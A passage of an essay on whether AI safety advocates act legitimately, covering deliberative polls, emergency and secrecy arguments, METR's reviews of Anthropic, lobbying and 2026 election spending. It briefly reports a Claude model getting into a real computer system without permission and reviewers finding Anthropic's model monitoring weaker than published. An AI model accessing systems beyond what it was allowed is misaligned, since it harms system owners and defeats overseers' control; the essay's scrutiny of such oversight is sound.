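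A citizens' assembly gives people much more time. Its members, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence over several days, discuss it and make recommendations. A deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is closer to a survey. Researchers question a random sample, send them balanced briefing papers, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then ask the original questions again. The change in answers estimates how the public's views would change if it had the time and information. A control group that answers both surveys without the discussion shows how much opinion would have moved anyway.

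One of the largest such polls on AI took place in October 2023. Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford ran it for Meta, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They discussed how chatbots should behave, including whether a chatbot may act like a human friend or partner. Participants generally became more favourable to AI, and majorities accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a machine. A second forum, on AI agents, followed in 2024 with about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. In 2025, other technology companies joined Meta in backing a third.

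Stanford's involvement made the discussion fairer than Meta could have made it alone, because outside advisers checked the briefing papers. But Meta paid for it, and the topic was how to design products like Meta's. Nobody asked participants whether Meta should be building more powerful systems at all. Meta promised to consider the results but was free to ignore them.

Taiwan's government came closer to acting on what people told it. In March 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and brought about 450 people together online, again using Stanford's method. They discussed false information and AI-generated scams, such as advertisements in which a faked celebrity recommends an investment. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, later said that more than 85 per cent supported the resulting measures. In July the legislature passed a law requiring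 online platforms to verify who is paying for advertisements. No rule obliged the legislature to act on the discussion, and fraud was so unpopular that it might have passed the law anyway. Still, participants could see within four months how their views had been dealt with.

An older British example shows that informed citizens can make distinctions a poll would miss. In 2019 the country's data protection regulator and a health research centre held two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester, with 18 people on each. Over five days the jurors heard from expert witnesses and considered whether accuracy or explanations mattered more when an AI system could not fully provide both. An oversight panel checked the material for bias. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, the jurors preferred accuracy. For screening job applicants and deciding how to deal with offenders, they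 thought explanations mattered at least as much. The regulator drew on their views in its guidance to companies.

A company can also ask the public for rules without first informing people about the subject. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. About half of the resulting list overlapped with the principles Anthropic already used. Anthropic trained a small experimental model on the public's list, but the company decided which proposals to leave out and how to turn the rest into training material. It later added one principle suggested by the exercise, about being accessible to people with disabilities, to the models it sold. The participants heard no experts and had no power over the result.

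None of these exercises asked people what to do about extinction, so they do not show whether an informed public would slow AI down. The favourable shift in Meta's forum is not evidence against a pause, because people can like a technology and still want safety rules for it. The exercises do show that members of the public can discuss AI well, which is one more reason to doubt that they must leave the subject to specialists.

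A real test would put the disputed question to a random sample of the public. Suppose a congressional committee invited 200 people to consider whether the government should be able to stop a company from training a more powerful model. Somebody from the AI Futures Project and somebody who shares the doubts of Kapoor and colleagues would both have to approve the briefing papers, and each would choose half the witnesses. Before and after the sessions, the organisers would ask participants how likely they thought a catastrophe was, how much delay to new medicines they would accept to avoid it, and whom they trusted to decide. The committee would promise in advance to answer each recommendation in writing. If an AI safety group wrote the briefing papers and chose all the witnesses, the second survey would mainly measure how persuasive the group was.

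### What an advocate may say in the public's name

On this evidence, an advocate may say that most Americans, including most Republicans, want the government to do more to regulate AI. Several pollsters with no obvious stake have found this using different questions. She may also say that most people are concerned about AI threatening human survival when asked about it, as long as she includes the words "when asked about it".

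She may not say that the public mainly fears extinction, because people more often talk about jobs, privacy, false information and their children. She also may not say that voters demand a halt to superintelligence. The best figure for that claim comes from an organisation that wants a halt, and it includes everyone who would accept going ahead once the technology was safe. She may not claim public support for the SAFE AI Act either, because none of these pollsters asked about placing government evaluators inside companies or limiting how fast models improve.

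The advocate's opponents have to be equally careful. A lobbyist can point out that one voter in a hundred ranks AI as the most important issue, but this doesn't show that the other ninety-nine are content with how AI companies are behaving. People can want oversight of these companies even if other issues decide their vote.

Any campaign may be tempted to count people as supporters because they are angry about a related problem. A man who signs a petition because a chatbot upset his daughter has not endorsed an international treaty on computer chips, even if the organisers believe that the chatbot's behaviour and the problem the treaty addresses have the same cause. Trotsky's Petersburg Committee made a similar mistake by acting before it asked the workers. The organisers could avoid this mistake by writing to the man to explain the treaty and ask whether he supports it.

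## Step four: test appeals to urgency and secrecy

Asking people what they want takes time, and they can't give a useful answer unless somebody tells them the facts. A group that wants to act without asking has two good arguments: a catastrophe may come before anybody can persuade the public, and some of the facts are too dangerous to publish. These arguments are sometimes true, but they are also very convenient for people who don't want to answer questions.

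### No time to persuade anyone

The argument from urgency has never been stronger than at the end of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) concludes, "We are running out of time". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its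 own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

Congress, meanwhile, has only a discussion draft. A bill has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and then a new regulator has to hire people and write rules. If that takes two years and the danger arrives in one, even a perfect law comes too late. Voters can't undo an irreversible disaster with what they learn from it. Waiting also leaves the companies deciding for everyone while the public deliberates.

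The best philosophical version of this argument is Mittiga's (2021) *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, which divides legitimacy into two layers. Foundational legitimacy depends on whether a government can keep its people safe, now and in the future. Contingent legitimacy depends on whether it uses its power in ways they can accept, which today usually means democracy and individual rights. A government can provide both in normal times, but the two may conflict in an emergency. Mittiga argues that safety should then take priority, as it did when democracies restricted movement and meetings during the COVID-19 pandemic. He asks what a government should do if a majority votes not to deal with a threat to its existence. Such a vote is plausible, since voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax. He intends the argument as a warning to act early, before only authoritarian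 measures are left.

Mittiga's argument gives an AI safety group only limited support. He is writing about governments, which have a duty to protect people and have courts, police and money to help them do it. Even if an emergency justified suspending the usual procedures, the extra power would go to the state and not to a research institute. He also criticises the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who put safety above everything else, for leaving it unclear who judges whether the ruler is keeping people safe. Mittiga's own account leaves it similarly unclear who decides whether there is an emergency when people disagree. This gap matters for AI because the evidence for an emergency still consists largely of forecasts, whereas in the 2020 pandemic anyone could see the hospitals filling up.

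Other scholars doubted that authoritarian powers would even work. According to Mittiga's *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (2025), Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace argued in the *Journal of Democracy* that states should not use them against climate change, partly because such powers are inherently dangerous. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), part of the same debate, argues that fossil-fuel interests can capture policy in democracies and autocracies alike. ZNetwork published a reply to Mittiga that blames the West's failure on too little democracy, not too much.

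The point about capture matters most for AI. A company can win over one office that can act alone more easily than a whole legislature, and AI companies have far more money to spend on lobbying than the people who worry about them.

### Testing a deadline

A deadline deserves extra scrutiny when it comes from the people who want the power. Cotra, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project all raised the alarm within a week in November, but their warnings weren't independent, because all three were interpreting METR's assessment. Cotra works at METR, although she took no part in the assessment, and she thanked two of the AI Futures Project's forecasters for their comments. A group's own forecast can still be right. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it's hard to accuse them of just confirming their expectations.

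The uncertainty in METR's estimate affects whether Congress has time to act. Suppose a dangerous ability was 24 months away at the old pace. At twice that pace, it is 12 months away. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3 times the old pace, it is about 18 or 8 months away. Congress could hold hearings and pass a bill in 18 months, but hardly in 8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate drops to 1.4, or about 17 months, when METR includes models from all developers. If the pace keeps rising, all these times shrink. A legislator who hears "within a year" should ask for the whole range. She can then prepare for the short end with measures she can drop if the long end proves right.

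Such measures have to be reversible. A regulator can lift an order that stops a training run for sixty days, but nobody can take back a model's weights, the files that make up the trained system, once a company has published them. Short measures also meet the threshold from step one, p > B/L, more easily. A sixty-day delay gives up much less benefit than a permanent ban, so B is smaller and a lower risk justifies it. But the delay does little good unless somebody uses it to test the model, repair a weakness or hold a vote.

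The public may also not need persuading. Most Americans already want the government to regulate AI more, and Taiwan went from sending text messages to passing a law in four months. A group that says there is no time to persuade the public may mean there is no time to win support for its particular plan.

Emergency powers also need an end date, and someone other than the person holding them should control it. In the Roman republic, the consuls named a dictator in a crisis, usually at the Senate's request, and he could serve for six months at most. Modern American law is looser because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and can renew them every year. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors have kept renewing it.

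The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A simple majority of the legislature could approve emergency powers for two or three months. The first two-month extension would need 60 per cent, the next 70 and every later one 80. Legislators would probably keep renewing the powers in an obvious emergency, but a fairly small minority could end them if the emergency was doubtful. The AI Futures Project's proposed delay until 2040 also has an end date, but it would last fourteen years and so needs the same consent as any ordinary policy.

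### Facts too dangerous to publish

If a researcher discovers that an AI model gives workable instructions for making a deadly virus, the most convincing way to prove it to the public would be to print the instructions. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software has a similar problem, because criminals can exploit the flaw until engineers repair it. Lenin defended secrecy only where the police made openness impossible, but the argument for withholding dangerous details applies even in the freest country, where a recipe would spread fastest.

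Anthropic faced such a case in April 2026, when it judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at breaking into computers for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could use the model to secure their software. Restricting access in this way was sensible because it let organisations at risk start fixing their software before attackers could use the model against them.

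The restriction was narrow and brief. It covered one model because of one kind of danger, and in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. It is less clear whether the danger was as great as the company thought. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding such flaws.

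Outside testing has limits. In June, METR (2026) tested a later model, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, but METR could not find the upper limit of its abilities and relied partly on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. The tasks included research and development, so the results provide little evidence about whether the April restriction was necessary.

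Anthropic alone decided which organisations would get access first. A hospital that wasn't among them had nobody to appeal to, even if it was an easy target. The company may also have gained from the decision, because news that a model is too powerful to sell is excellent advertising. The restriction probably wasn't wrong, but these are good reasons for an official outside the company to check such a decision within weeks.

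### What METR saw and the public did not

Anthropic wants outside evaluators to make up for what it keeps secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so the company gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR's 2026 reviews are the best evidence of how well this works.

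An outside reader can catch mistakes. Anthropic's February risk report argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative, and that the evidence in the report did not support its conclusion. METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because new evidence had appeared since the model's release.

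She can also compare what a company publishes with what it writes privately. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. "Less than two" was accurate, but "about two" would have given a senator a better idea of the speedup. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

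Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and also reached a more worrying view after reading the private version. Examples Anthropic had withheld led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto this review, but published no veto and made no redactions.

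Even preparing documents for an outsider can help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company, while collecting records for METR in August, found a set that its own search had missed. Those records contained a fourth case of a Claude model getting into a real computer system without permission.

The public still has to take a lot on trust. Under the terms it announced in October, Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). It used that power on the November assessment to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where the redactions mattered but couldn't reveal what had been removed.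 Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

Readers also have to trust METR. It took no payment for the work, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff for this work, and Anthropic can revoke its access.

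SE Gyges is right that METR has no power over Anthropic. But METR is not a useless check, because it found things the public would not otherwise have known. As a means of accountability, it helps people a lot in learning what happened, somewhat in getting reasons, and hardly at all in imposing consequences.

A parliamentary committee can do more if it can see the evidence. In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December, saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

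Byrne has the better argument. Rival companies learn nothing from a document that a few members of parliament read in a locked room, and members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee already read secret intelligence under strict rules. Committees sometimes leak, so Anthropic could reasonably insist on similar rules. White's letter also gives two reasons for secrecy. Helping rivals go faster might be dangerous for everyone, and it would certainly be bad for Anthropic's business. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena the full report.

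### The unilateralist's curse

A group may pass all these tests, sincerely want the best for everybody, and still have a reason not to act alone. Suppose ten groups each know a secret that would do more harm than good if it came out. Each has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging publication as good. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is

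1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

With fifty groups it would be 92 per cent. In general, if N groups each have a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. The harm happens because the most optimistic group decides for all the others, even though no group in the example is selfish or especially careless.

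The idea comes from auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that the winner may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. If the ten groups voted instead, a majority would publish only if at least six were wrong at once, and the chance of that is about three in a million. Both figures assume that the groups make mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same source, the chance of a mistake would be 5 per cent whether they voted or not.

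Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- Talk first. The groups share their evidence and reasoning. This often helps, but they may go on disagreeing, and sometimes sharing the information is the very thing that is dangerous.
- Allow for the curse. Before acting, each group imagines that it is the most optimistic of them all and asks whether the act would still look good. In practice it should act only if the benefit seems well above zero, and the more groups there are, the higher it should set the bar.
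- Defer to a common decision. The groups follow the law, hold a vote, or at least act only if they think a vote would go their way. A group can go on saying that the decision is wrong.

American microbiologists chose the third remedy in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They waited until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines the following February. But most people at the conference were biologists, and the wider public had no vote. Bostrom and colleagues say a vote should perhaps include everyone the decision affects, but leave the question open. AI developers need an answer, because a vote among the companies that can build a dangerous model would leave out nearly everyone it might harm.

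The curse applies to AI companies. Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from the public, but the restriction could protect people only until another company built a model equally good at hacking and decided to sell it. A law that binds all the companies solves this problem. The curse also applies to anyone in the AI safety community who is considering something drastic, such as leaking a model's design. That person should ask why others who know as much have decided against it.

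The opposite danger is that any one group can block something good. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that all the others support. Suppose an AI system would help doctors find new antibiotics, but the law lets any of ten bodies stop its release, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that at least one would block it is again about 40 per cent. Adding vetoes therefore makes the law more cautious but does not necessarily improve its results.

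Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their advice. Much progress came from people most of their contemporaries opposed. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to it presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this concession as a reason to reject the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the public might have voted for Ellsberg's leak even if his colleagues wouldn't have.

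Their second reply is more convincing. Ellsberg told citizens what their government was doing so that they could judge it. A group that secretly acts for the public takes that chance away. His example therefore supports whistleblowers much more than a small group that wants to make policy alone.

### A checklist for a justified exception

Suppose the head of a federal AI office learns that a model in training can probably break into hospital computers. Explaining how would help criminals, so she wants to stop the training at once without giving the public her full reasons. A law should let her do so only if all four of these conditions hold:

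1. The power is narrow. Her order names the model, the danger and what the company must stop doing. If it would be enough to keep the model off the internet, she orders that instead.
2. It has a fixed end. The order expires after sixty days. Only a court or a congressional committee can extend it, and each extension needs fresh evidence.
3. Somebody independent sees the evidence. This reader doesn't depend on the company or on her office, and ideally is more sceptical about AI risk than she is. The reader sees everything and may tell the public whether it supports the order. Neither the company nor the office can edit that verdict.
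4. The public reviews it later. The office announces the order immediately and publishes its reasons by a date set in advance, leaving out only details that are still dangerous. OpenAI's board gave little explanation when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and people could not judge whether it had been right. If the review finds that she exaggerated the danger, she can lose her job.

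## Step five: choose a route to influence and the checks on it

Most AI safety groups want ordinary laws and will never need an emergency order. They can pursue those laws by a quiet route or a public one, and many use both. On the quiet route, they work through officials, policy staff paid by outside funders, private drafts and jobs at AI companies. On the public route, they use campaigns, coalitions, protests and elections. Different people can stop a group on each route, so the choice affects how accountable the group is.

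### The quiet route

A senator who has to vote on AI may have nobody in her office who understands it. A nonprofit offers to lend her an expert for a year for free. The expert explains the bills and drafts amendments, and the senator can reject any of this work. After a few months, though, the expert may be the only person in the office who can tell a good amendment from a bad one. The expert has then moved from advising to drafting rules without anyone deciding on that change.

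The Horizon Institute for Public Service arranges such placements. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, it trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, committees, federal departments and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding the salaries of more than a dozen such fellows. Politico warned that the network might benefit companies with ties to it and crowd out other worries about AI. Lazzaro (2023), summing up the story for Fortune, wrote that the funder was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

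The AI researcher Deborah Raji said that the licences she believed Open Philanthropy wanted for AI developers would entrench the few companies able to get them. The New American, a conservative magazine that relayed her remarks from Politico, also quoted Open Philanthropy's spokesman, who said that Horizon was a separate organisation and dismissed the idea that the funder had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. But Horizon's first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy can influence a fellow without instructing her if she hopes to stay in AI policy afterwards, because she knows that it pays for much of the work in that field.

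The programme continued after the scandal. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies in 2024 that such fellows might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* cites Horizon's own figure of more than 150 people moved into technology policy in three years. In the summer of 2026, Horizon was advertising on a Rutgers University jobs site for fellows to start in 2027.

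Congress now has other sources of AI expertise too. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists a 2026 fellow working on AI for the minority staff of the House Judiciary Committee. The free-market think tank R Street runs evening sessions for congressional staff, advertised in its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*. Evening sessions only weakly offset the influence of a full-time colleague, but a senator can still get a second opinion.

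Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the quiet route with parts of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and the testing and transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act. But policy that a few officials adopt on expert advice is easy to reverse or weaken, because it has few voters to defend it when those officials leave. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its rules.

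Jobs at AI companies have the same weakness, because researchers can change what a company does only as long as its executives let them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It broke up the team less than a year later, and Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Felix de Simone of the protest group PauseAI US told Transformer that some people in AI safety still see certain companies as "good guys", but he thinks all of them are running the same dangerous race.

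An official, a company's management, a funder or the next government can therefore stop a group on the quiet route by declining its help. The public can do little, because most people don't know the group is involved.

### How it looks from outside

Richard Ngo worked at OpenAI when he tried to explain to the AI safety community why outsiders distrust it. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its members intend. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, favors people who share its worries when giving out jobs and grants, recruits students and tries to keep some research from being released. He thought it sought power more than most advocacy groups, partly because many members expect the rest of the world to act too late.

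Outsiders can't see a group's motives, and a selfish group gaining power could give the same noble reasons as a sincere one. So people often judge a proposal by who would gain power from it, which Ngo considered a useful habit in a world where many arguments are excuses. For example, in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), the money-in-politics watchdog Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in political gifts from AI companies and their leaders. The total includes both Anthropic, which funds the campaign for stricter rules, and investors who oppose such rules.

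Ngo advised the community to do more to inform the public and prevent anyone from gaining too much power over AI. He also told members to stop seeing it as their job to *ensure* that things go well. Someone who believes that will want to control anyone unreasonable enough to spoil the plan, and each attempt at control provokes resistance that seems to call for more control. A later commenter thought the post had aged badly because American politics makes any prominent issue partisan, however considerately people raise it. That may be true, but it is an objection to Ngo's remedy. His account of why outsiders are suspicious still holds.

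Alfour thinks the community is wrong to be coy about what it believes. His group, ControlAI, advertises to the public and sends politicians unsolicited emails asking for meetings, where it talks openly about extinction. Other experts had told him that politicians could not hear such things and that he should stick to "current issues". Alfour reports that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 have backed its campaign for binding regulation.

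The count is ControlAI's own, lawmakers who accept such a meeting are probably more open-minded than the rest, and supporting a campaign is much easier than voting for a costly law. Still, the experts who expected politicians to refuse were wrong about many of them. Speaking plainly also makes a group easier to hold to account. A lawmaker who hears its real reason for wanting a bill can judge that reason, and if she backs the campaign publicly, her voters can ask her why.

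### The public route

A campaign produces policy by making politicians expect to gain or lose votes. The organisers Transformer interviewed want to start with people AI already affects. McCoy would begin with graduates who can't find work and women humiliated by fake sexual images, because they will fight hardest. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, describes a family in Ohio. The father dislikes the new AI rules at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Sherman wants AI safety advocates to work on all of these problems, then talk to the people they reach about the risk of extinction. Akshyae Singh, who runs a fellowship for people who make social media videos about AI, says his own parents understand the danger when he explains it.

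Leicht objected in 2025 that such a movement would probably be "captured by reductive overtones" and muddle the debate with bad proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that the two sides can't agree on facts such as how much water data centres use. Cathy Rogers, who studies protest movements at Social Change Lab, answered that many technical people underestimate the public. She pointed out that climate campaigners form one movement despite using very different tactics, because they share a goal. She was less sure that people worried about copyright, jobs and superintelligence could agree on a goal.

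Whether the organisers or Leicht are right depends on whether a victory for one partner helps the others pass their laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. This is strong evidence that the anger can win votes. But blocking a data centre in one town doesn't settle who should test a model for its ability to make viruses, and the company may build somewhere else.

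Coalition partners also limit which deals a group can accept. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Representative Trahan over a draft bill that would have strengthened federal safety rules and overridden many state laws. The advertisements left out the safety provisions, and one ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht, who admits he liked the draft, thinks a coalition that includes unions and child-safety groups could never have given up state laws in exchange for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation could answer that state laws are worth defending until Congress passes something better. Leicht sees this limit as a drawback, but it is also a check, because it lets people outside the AI safety community stop that community from making a bargain on their behalf.

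The public route is slow. British abolitionists formed their committee in 1787, and Parliament banned the slave trade twenty years later. Organisers also lose control of their message as more people join. But a campaign that bores or repels people fails publicly, and voters, rival campaigners and its own members can all help make it fail.

### What the 2026 election money bought

American law lets a super PAC raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First (not the British polling firm) wants stronger safeguards. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) covers the closest races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M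 ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) trace some of the money.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Large known gifts | $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | $20 million from Anthropic to the network's nonprofit, and $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
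| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost | About $15 million for Bores |
| Some other races | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, together with a pro-data-centre group (lost); $590,428 for Aaron Flint (lost); $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (won) | $857,426 for Moskowitz's opponent, Scott Singer (lost); $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (won) |

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the safety side had so far spent nearly $28 million and its opponents $22 million. Anthropic stipulated that its gift must not go towards elections. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because a nonprofit can use the gift to pay for other work and free up other donors' money for campaigning.

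The fight over Bores shows how little such sums can buy. Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending had at least "served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). After that the networks largely avoided close contests, and by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win Congress, so a Republican's defeat that year is weak evidence about whether AI money works.

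A high success rate doesn't either. Molly White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examined Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI groups copied. Fairshake boasted of backing the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. A journalist who receives an overall success rate should ask for the rate in competitive races.

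Employees of AI companies are about to become very rich from share sales, and many will want to spend money on AI safety. If it all goes through a few organisations, Leicht argues, opponents will have an easy target and will need only a fraction of the money to cancel its effect. Some politicians already avoid the subject for fear of attracting such a fight. Leicht wants many competing safety groups with different politics. This would reduce correlated error in the advice politicians hear. It would do less about the donors, who would still work for the same few companies. Leicht also concedes that the plan may strike people as "undemocratic, technocratic, elitist".

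### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, who had written online about the risk of extinction from AI. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes how the arrest drew attention to two protest groups whose online forums Moreno-Gama had joined.

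PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and described the suspect's connection with the group. He had posted 34 messages on its public server in about two years, but had never held a role or attended an event. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages, then stopped on realising that investigators might need them. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting when someone told him yes. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder. Its head, Anthony Aguirre, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

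Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that no one should be surprised when constant talk of imminent extinction drives a young, anxious follower to extremes. PauseAI replied that frightened people look for something to do, and that without peaceful movements they would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing campaigners for regulation with people who want to destroy technology.

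One attack can't settle whether organising makes violence more or less likely. Both mechanisms are plausible, and PauseAI has an obvious interest in the claim that organising makes it less likely. A group can at least control what its own people say. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, expelled Stop AI's two founders from her movement because they wanted to break the law, and Stop AI later removed them too.

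### Disclosure of funders and drafts

Disclosure is an appropriate check at every level of influence. It is nearly the only appropriate check on a group that only argues in public, because people shouldn't need permission to speak.

Voters used this check in 2026. Super PACs have to report their spending to the Federal Election Commission, and White runs a public tracker built on those reports. Common Dreams reported that the campaign group Demand Progress had launched another, though it follows only Leading the Future. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" for having the industry's support, and Andrews won.

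The reports are incomplete. Bot Mutiny, citing Sledge's investigation, says Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules. Public First's nonprofit generally doesn't have to name its donors, so although Anthropic announced its gift, another donor could stay anonymous.

Knowing about a conflict of interest also helps less than people expect. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and their listeners didn't discount the advice nearly enough, so a senator who learns who funds an adviser still needs a second adviser.

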